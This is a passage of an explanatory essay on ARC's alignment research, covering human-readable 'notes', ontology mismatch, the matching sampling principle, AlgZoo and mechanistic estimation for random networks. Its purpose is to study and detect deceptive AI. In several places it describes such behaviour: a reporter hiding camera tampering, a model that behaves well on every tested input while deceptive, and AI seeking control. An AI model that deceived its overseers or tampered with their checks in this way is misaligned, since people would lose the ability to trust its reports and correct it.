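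### Notes in the form of a network

Irving thought the notes would probably end up being a network's parameters, or something that closely mirrored them. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Christiano also came to doubt that another model could make a huge set of notes simple enough for people.

Barnes described a version in which the notes are a neural network with written labels on its parts. The search adjusts the parameters and labels together. In the husky example, people might see parts labelled "fur detector" and "pointed-ear detector", both feeding into the husky detector. If the husky detector used only a snow detector, people would find the notes implausible. If the labels were wrong, people who relied on them would misclassify photos and the score would fall. The network can handle edges and textures without anyone describing them, so the written part can be much shorter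 than a full text.

However, the notes could just tell people to copy the answers of a large network. People would then predict very well without learning anything, and they would again have to trust a network on questions they can't check. Barnes wanted the human prior to penalize such notes, so that notes revealing more of the network's structure would score higher. As in the husky example, a prior that counts only once can't do this if the opaque notes predict even slightly better over a very large dataset. The readable notes would have to predict practically as well as the network.

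Machine-learning researchers have built similar systems on a smaller scale. A concept bottleneck model decides which of a set of concepts apply to an input, then uses only those concepts to answer. In the original versions, people chose the concepts in advance. Researchers have also proposed searching for the questions whose answers best explain a dataset. These systems avoid the hardest part of the problem, because a list of concepts or questions is much easier to read than notes containing everything a frontier model has learned.

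### What the search costs

ARC's goal was to find the best change to people's understanding that a search could find with the compute needed to train the unaligned benchmark. If searching for notes were as efficient as ordinary training, people could get the benefits of gradient descent without the extra resources that science requires.

Even then, the method might not be competitive. If developers trained the predictor as usual, at a cost of *C*, and spent another *C* on the notes, the overhead would be 1. To keep it below 0.1, the search would have to replace the usual training or build on its results. If the search replaced that training, its cost plus that of the imitators and the final network would have to be less than 1.1*C*. A search as efficient as ordinary training would cost *C*, leaving less than 0.1*C* for the imitators and the final network.

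The imitators increase the compute needed for the search. An ordinary network has to learn a single mapping from photos to labels, but an imitator has to learn how people's answers depend on both the photo and the notes. Every step of the search uses the imitators' predictions, so any extra computation they need is repeated at each step. The total may be manageable if the imitators only have to be accurate for notes close to the current ones.

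The search may also be slow, because gradient descent makes small numerical changes, while replacing a word changes a sentence abruptly. Barnes suggested having people demonstrate useful changes to the notes and training a model to propose similar ones. Christiano instead suggested using gradient descent to adjust a short list of numbers from which another model would generate the notes. The notes could also include a network already trained on the data, so that the search wouldn't start from scratch.

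Barnes thought the main difficulty was finding a form for the notes that people could understand and that was about as easy to optimise as a neural network. In April 2021 she did not think anyone had a version that would work, though she described Christiano as vaguely optimistic. Nobody could calculate the overhead without knowing the notes' form. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that researchers could overcome the technical problems, as they had assumed for the assistants, and looked for a way the method could still fail.

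### Notes without a diamond

ARC wanted the search to add facts about transistors and leave people's ideas of diamonds and robbers as they were. But it found that the best notes for predicting footage might describe the vault in completely different terms and never mention a diamond. People who used those notes could forecast every frame and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room, so the operator could label only what the camera would show.

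ARC called this an ontology mismatch. An ontology is the set of things used to describe the world, such as people and cats, or atoms. In another AXRP interview, in December 2021, Christiano imagined a model that represents the world only as atoms. It could easily search for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, but searching for the action that makes people happy would be much harder. The model could still talk about happiness, because it can predict what a person would say. If developers used those predictions to choose its actions, it would choose actions that make people look happy on camera.

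The unfamiliar terms could also describe the world on a larger scale than people usually do. Christiano and colleagues imagined an AI that predicts the distant future using principles about the spread of ideas, without referring to what any individual wants or believes. Someone would then have to work out what its forecasts implied for individuals.

People's prior might favour notes that keep familiar words, but it would have to be extraordinarily strong to outweigh even a small improvement in prediction. Suppose people give each correct prediction of the footage a probability of 0.90 with the familiar notes and 0.91 with the strange ones. Over a million predictions, the familiar notes would score higher overall only if people had initially found them about 10⁴⁷⁹⁹ times more plausible. Developers could forbid strange notes, but they would have to accept worse predictions than a competitor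 who allowed them.

The search might also keep the word "diamond" but change what it means. In the new notes, "diamond present" could stand for whatever makes the camera show a diamond, which would work perfectly for predicting footage. If the operator used the notes to plan a theft in which the camera's picture freezes, the notes would list the diamond as present throughout. An operator who relied on them would say the diamond was still there after it had gone. ARC thought this could be worse than losing the word, because people might not notice the change and would train the reporter on false labels.

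Adding questions about the diamond to the search would not be enough to determine what "diamond" means. People could answer these questions only for episodes they understood, so notes that define "diamond" by how it looks would pass, as the human simulator did.

A builder could answer the counterexample by arguing that the best notes within the budget will always keep the concepts people care about, with their meanings unchanged. Christiano and colleagues gave no such argument. The builder could instead accept unfamiliar notes and explain how people would find the diamond in them. ARC wanted a description of how people would know that a translation was right, for any model of the world the breaker might propose, and not just a claim that they would probably recognise the right one. The procedure could be far too slow to use in practice, as long as there was good reason to think that a team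 of people and assistants would succeed given enough time.

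## Explaining the trained model instead of rediscovering what it knows

Even if the best notes for predicting the vault's footage never mentioned a diamond, people would still have the notes. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that people can study a model of the world that gradient descent has produced, even if they could never have discovered it through science. They imagined aliens giving people the code of the simulated universe they live in, a computer able to run it, and the program that turns the simulation into video. Working out the rules from the inside might have taken people tens of thousands of years. With the code, they could watch each step of the simulation and see how it produced a video of themselves walking around and talking, and ARC thought they might make sense of it in a few years.

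This changes the cost argument, because the task is only to explain a trained predictor that can be inspected, not to rediscover what it has learned. ARC has since built a research programme on the hope that a computer can find such an explanation using roughly as much compute as it took to train the model.

### Recognising a correct account

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, as with the factors of RSA-2048, and studying a trained model could have a similar advantage over studying nature. A scientist who investigates memory chips has to guess which variables matter, build an experiment and wait for the result. The predictor's variables are all in a computer's memory, so someone who suspects that one of them records the diamond's position can change it and see within seconds whether the diamond moves in the predicted footage.

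ARC hoped that the right match between the predictor's variables and everyday things would be obvious once someone found it, but nobody has shown this. A variable that meant "the camera will show a diamond" would pass the test just described, because changing it would also change the footage.

Having the code also doesn't guarantee that we can learn from it. In a 2026 account of its research, ARC noted that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling a program so that no feasible computation on the scrambled code reveals more than the program's inputs and outputs do. If a network's parameters were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore wants to watch the network while it trains and record each piece of structure as it forms.

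### An explanation that grows with the model

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives reasons to think this might be efficient enough to be practical. It drops the requirement that people understand the explanation, which is instead a formal account of why a model behaves as it does, written for a computer to use. The explanation must be specific enough to distinguish between two reasons for the same forecast. For example, a model may often predict that a smiling face will appear on camera because it predicts that a person will be standing there, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera.

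ARC first hoped that explaining a simple behaviour of a model the size of GPT-3, such as a tendency to use "happy" and "smile" together, would take no more parameters than the model's own 175 billion. No person could read such an explanation, but a computer could search for it while the model trained. If developers found models by trying random settings, an explanation of the same size would take no longer to find than the model. If they instead improved a model through small random changes, the search would keep pace only if each change to the model required an equal or smaller change to the explanation. ARC thought that an argument covering this case could probably be extended to gradient descent.

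ARC also found an exception in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules about their neighbours. The rules take about 200 bits to write down, but the reason for some regularity on the grid might be a particular pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be larger than the system it explains. ARC's example of such a pattern was the glider, a small group of cells that travels across the grid. Gliders cause noticeable regularities only if they often arise by chance among random cells, so a search that examines as many random cells as the simulation does should find them too. ARC therefore revised its claim to say that finding an explanation should take no more computation than finding the model and running it.

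ARC had no strong argument for this conjecture and no convincing counterexample. It thought the conjecture was closely related to the more basic question of whether training on perfect labels for every plan, however complicated, could find a program that separates plans that protect the diamond from plans that tamper with the camera. If it couldn't, the predictor would not contain knowledge of the tampering in any useful sense, and no method could train an honest reporter.

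Even if the conjecture is true, finding the explanation may take more compute than ARC originally hoped. ARC had hoped that a reporter would add an overhead of only about 10%. Its *Competing with sampling*, published in 2025, considers an explanation that takes as long to find as the model, which is an overhead of 1, and calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". That is close to the assistants' overhead of 1.049 in the invented example of rules and patterns. However, ARC's conjecture would limit the overhead for every kind of knowledge, however messy, whereas the relative compute needed to learn a pattern through science could be 50 or 5,000. The formal version of the conjecture also ignores constant factors, so it would still hold if explaining a model always took ten times as much compute as training it.

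### Estimates that come with a reason

ARC decided to judge the quality of an explanation by using it to estimate a number, such as how often the model is right or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. A mechanistic estimate derives this number from the network's structure. The usual alternative is sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results.

Suppose a network has 2³⁰ possible inputs, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. If someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time, sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator without an explanation for these results counts the hundred checked outputs as 1 and still uses 0 for the rest, so its estimate is 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million.

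This strictness matters because a deceptive model could behave well on every input that anyone tries. It looks absurd if the network really does always output 1, but ARC believes that a short explanation of that fact would then exist, and that the estimator would answer 1 given that explanation.

Knowing the structure also helps with rare events. In one of ARC's examples, a detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions are all true. If each has a probability of one in a million and the explanation shows that they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

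ARC calls its central conjecture the matching sampling principle. Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the network's outputs. The principle says that every network has an explanation, no larger than the network up to a constant factor, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well in about the same time:

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the outputs

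In this form the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore requires a single explanation to work for a large family of questions, and measures the average error on randomly chosen questions. A stronger version is that, for any training procedure, another procedure can monitor the training and build the explanation in time proportional to the training time.

### A network with ten parameters

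ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task. The smallest one ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and is trained to give the position of the second-largest of two numbers, meaning the smaller one.

ARC worked out how to build a perfect version by hand. The network has two memory cells, and it replaces any negative value in them with zero. After reading the first number, *x*₀, it stores *x*₀ and −*x*₀. After reading the second, *x*₁, it stores *x*₁ − *x*₀ and *x*₀ − *x*₁. The score for the first position is the first cell minus the second, and the score for the second position is the second cell minus the first. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the cells hold (3, 0) and then (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly chooses the first position.

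The trained network does almost the same thing, but its parameters are slightly off. The difference between its two scores has the form

*a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, the network is right as long as the correct one of the two is larger, and it is. In the other two, they should be equal, and they agree to about one part in 2¹¹. From this ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took only a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision.

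A good estimate might still rest on unexplained coincidences, so ARC also uses what it calls surprise accounting. This adds up, in bits, how surprising the facts used in the explanation are, and how surprising the network's accuracy remains once someone has the explanation. A check that could equally well have gone either way costs one bit. For the ten-parameter network, the bill is:

| What the explanation relies on | Bits |
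|---|---:|
| The signs of ten parameters and the sizes of four | 14 |
| Which of *a*₀ and *a*₁ is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality in two regions, at 11 bits each | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC compares the total with the amount of selection that went into the network, also in bits. Training makes unlikely parameter settings likely, so it can account for some number of surprising facts. ARC considers the network fully understood if the explanation relies on no more surprising facts than training can account for. It thought 40 bits plausibly met this test.

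### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking every region works only for very small networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, the largest for which it makes that claim.

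The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out roughly what five of its sixteen memory cells do. One holds the largest number before the most recent one. Others help the network track the largest number with one particular earlier number left out, which is useful because the second-largest number becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-cell network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

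But most of the other eleven cells in the trained network depend on many cells at once, and ARC could not match them to parts of its handmade version. The approximations it used for the first five also introduce errors, which grow for the more complicated cells. ARC could not combine its findings to estimate the 95.3% as efficiently as sampling does. It set this as a public challenge and would consider success a major breakthrough. In August 2026 Christiano still described explaining the AlgZoo networks as a huge milestone that ARC had not reached.

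A model with a trillion parameters is more than two billion times as large as this network. That comparison may be too pessimistic, since people did most of the AlgZoo analysis by hand and ARC regards it as a warm-up for an automatic method. But nobody can measure how an automatic method's cost grows with model size until one works on a network of this kind.

### Networks with random parameters

ARC has made more progress with untrained networks. Every network starts with random parameters, so an explanation built up during training has to start by explaining the random network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the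 next.

The method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of values it receives from the layer before. It describes these distributions with cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with averages and covariances. Later cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Including more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

For a layer width of *n* units and an error of about ε, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε², and the new method takes time proportional to *n*/ε². Wu and colleagues proved this for fixed-depth networks with a mathematically convenient type of unit, when the required error is small enough. In tests with 256 ordinary units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version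 did worse than sampling.

They also estimated the probabilities of rare outputs, around 1 in 570,000, to within 30%, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples would take. That many ordinary samples would usually contain no such output. For a safety method, this may matter more than the saving in compute, because developers want to know about failures too rare to appear in tests.

Wu and colleagues then trained a small network to imitate a random one, using mechanistic estimates of the loss in place of examples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspected that the estimates became less reliable as the small network learned, because the method's guarantees cover only random parameters.

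ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares these results to the first step of a proof by induction. The other step would be a rule for updating the explanation each time gradient descent changes the network. Training can make some later cumulants important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones to track. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the final layer of parameters is trained. It believed it could collect the necessary information during training, but it could sum the resulting terms efficiently only when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input. In 2026 ARC wrote that it did not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of using learned structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

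In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described experiments on trained language models with one to four layers. Methods that used a model's internals to estimate the probability of rare outputs beat simple sampling, but so far the best methods overall have treated the model as a black box.

In 2026 ARC opened a contest to improve its estimates for random networks, because its own methods break down as networks get deeper. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units and allowed about 2.2 × 10¹² operations for each, enough to run the network roughly 65,000 times. Submissions closed on 17 October. Contestants could use AI without limit. ARC noted that progress on some of its core problems now has a clear numerical measure, and AI agents have done their best research on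 problems of that kind.

### Facts that nothing inside the model explains

David Matolcsi worked on these problems at ARC until January 2025 and left because he doubted the programme. He set out his objections in a series of posts, which ARC announced on its website.

He worried most about what he called empirical regularities. For example, GPT-2 follows the word "Barack" with "Obama" for reasons that lie in American political history, and no one can derive those reasons from what is inside the network. An explanation of the network therefore has to take some facts as given. But if it could take any fact as given, it could include "this model behaves well when asked to", which would make it useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well.

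Asking for deeper explanations creates a different problem. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects the two. A search that favours deep explanations might spend its compute rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never learned. The search could then use any multiple of the model's training compute, and might exhaust its budget before reaching anything relevant to deception. This directly threatens ARC's claim about the compute needed to explain a model. Training compute can limit that amount only if the search stops at what the model has learned.

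ARC gave a fuller reply in 2026, which separates facts about the data from facts about computation. Given the rules of chess and the opponent, the effect of losing a queen is a fact about computation, and ARC thinks a good explanation should account for it completely. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact about the data, which an explanation can assume. An explanation couldn't assume "This model always behaves well", because that claim is about as complicated as the model itself.

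ARC also now looks for a single explanation, roughly as large as the model, that covers everything the model has learned, instead of explaining one chosen behaviour at a time. The estimator handles any remaining detail that follows no pattern, and can work out more of it with more compute. ARC therefore no longer has to decide which behaviours to prioritise in a limited search, but it still has to choose which facts about the data to include.

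This reply makes the objection more precise but does not settle it. ARC acknowledged that the new plan is more ambitious and moves more of the difficulty to its early stages. ARC could not test whether the search would stop at what the model knows until it had a working search.

Matolcsi also pointed out that people often explain events by someone's goals. A shopper expects to find food on the shelves because the staff are competent and their job is to stock them. But "a competent AI is trying to make the camera show a diamond" is equally true of an AI that guards the diamond and one that tampers with the camera. The problem gets worse if the vault's AI builds another AI to do the job. ARC replied that its methods are meant to align the AI systems people train, and cannot guarantee that those systems will align any AI they build themselves.

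Matolcsi also objected that ARC might have to ask a company to train a new model from scratch, because if the explanation has to grow from the beginning of training, it is too late to start one for a model that already exists. Most training compute usually goes into an early stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers may build several products on the result. If training the new model took as much compute as training the original, and the explanation took the same amount again, the overhead would be 2.

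### What ARC now expects

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. He described the programme as two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thought the first was very likely true and the second less than 50% likely. The main support for the second is that mathematicians have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and have usually been able to explain them by hand too. He hopes that gradient descent can similarly be used to find explanations for what models learn through gradient descent.

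Christiano put the chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI made its work obsolete at about 10%. Matolcsi recalled that his colleagues had usually said 10% to 20%, while he put it at practically zero. Christiano also said that ARC would be prepared to abandon a method that did not scale as well as training does, and that if the programme was going to fail, ARC had a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

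ARC envisions watching a model's training, turning the structure that forms into information for an estimator, and estimating how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Developers would then train the model to lower that estimate. ARC hopes for a "manageable alignment tax" but gives no figure.

Even an explanation that takes little compute to find might not tell the vault's owners whether the diamond is safe. They could ask for the probability that a thorough investigation would find something badly wrong, and Christiano expects this estimate to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take control. But the estimate would miss tampering that no investigation could uncover, the case ARC's 2021 report was about. To catch such tampering, ARC hopes to define the diamond's presence as whatever normally causes the camera to show it, so that a different cause would count as a warning. Christiano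 called this approach far from complete. According to ARC, nobody has turned detecting results produced "for the wrong reasons" into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the work is mostly on hold.

### What interpretability costs today

Most interpretability research aims to give people a partial understanding of a model, a more modest goal than ARC's. Its costs are known in a few cases. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's activations as combinations of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People can then look at what activates each feature and try to name it.

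In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and wrote that finding all of the model's features with the same method would take far more compute than training the model did. In the same year Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of autoencoders, and reported that training them took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The set also covered a smaller model and parts of a larger one, so training it took less than 15% of the compute used to train all three models.

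These figures are compatible, because Gemma Scope did not try to find every feature. They show that a developer can get a useful but incomplete list of a model's concepts for close to the 10% ARC hoped a reporter would cost. A complete list could cost more than the model. Even a complete list would not be an explanation in ARC's sense, because it would not show how the features combine to produce the model's behaviour.

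Anthropic began to trace such combinations in 2025. It reported that people needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of tens of words, and that the method captured only part of the model's computation. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. If AI agents did this work as well as people, they could do it for much less money, but someone would have to check that their explanations of the model were correct.

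### Training models to use human concepts

Developers could try to avoid having to explain unfamiliar concepts by rewarding the predictor for being easy to study. ARC objected that such a predictor might forecast less well than a competitor's. Christiano added that the reward would be hard to design. If developers rewarded a network for having interesting parts, it might grow parts that looked interesting and did nothing. They would need to check that the parts people recognised were producing the forecasts, and researchers have no way to do this that would be reliable while the network was being rewarded for having such parts. To meet ARC's standard, someone would also have to show that every model with alien concepts has a comprehensible counterpart of similar complexity that performs just as well.

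AlgZoo provides a little evidence that comprehensible methods do not always perform worse. In all three cases, the network that ARC designed by hand was more accurate than the trained one. The first was 100% accurate, while its trained counterpart had an error rate of 1 in 13,000. The other two were 99.99% and 99% accurate, against 98.5% and 95.3% for the trained networks. But the third handmade network needed 22 memory cells where the trained one had 16. All three also perform a task that any programmer already knows how to do, whereas the vault's owners would need a comprehensible substitute for knowledge that no person has.
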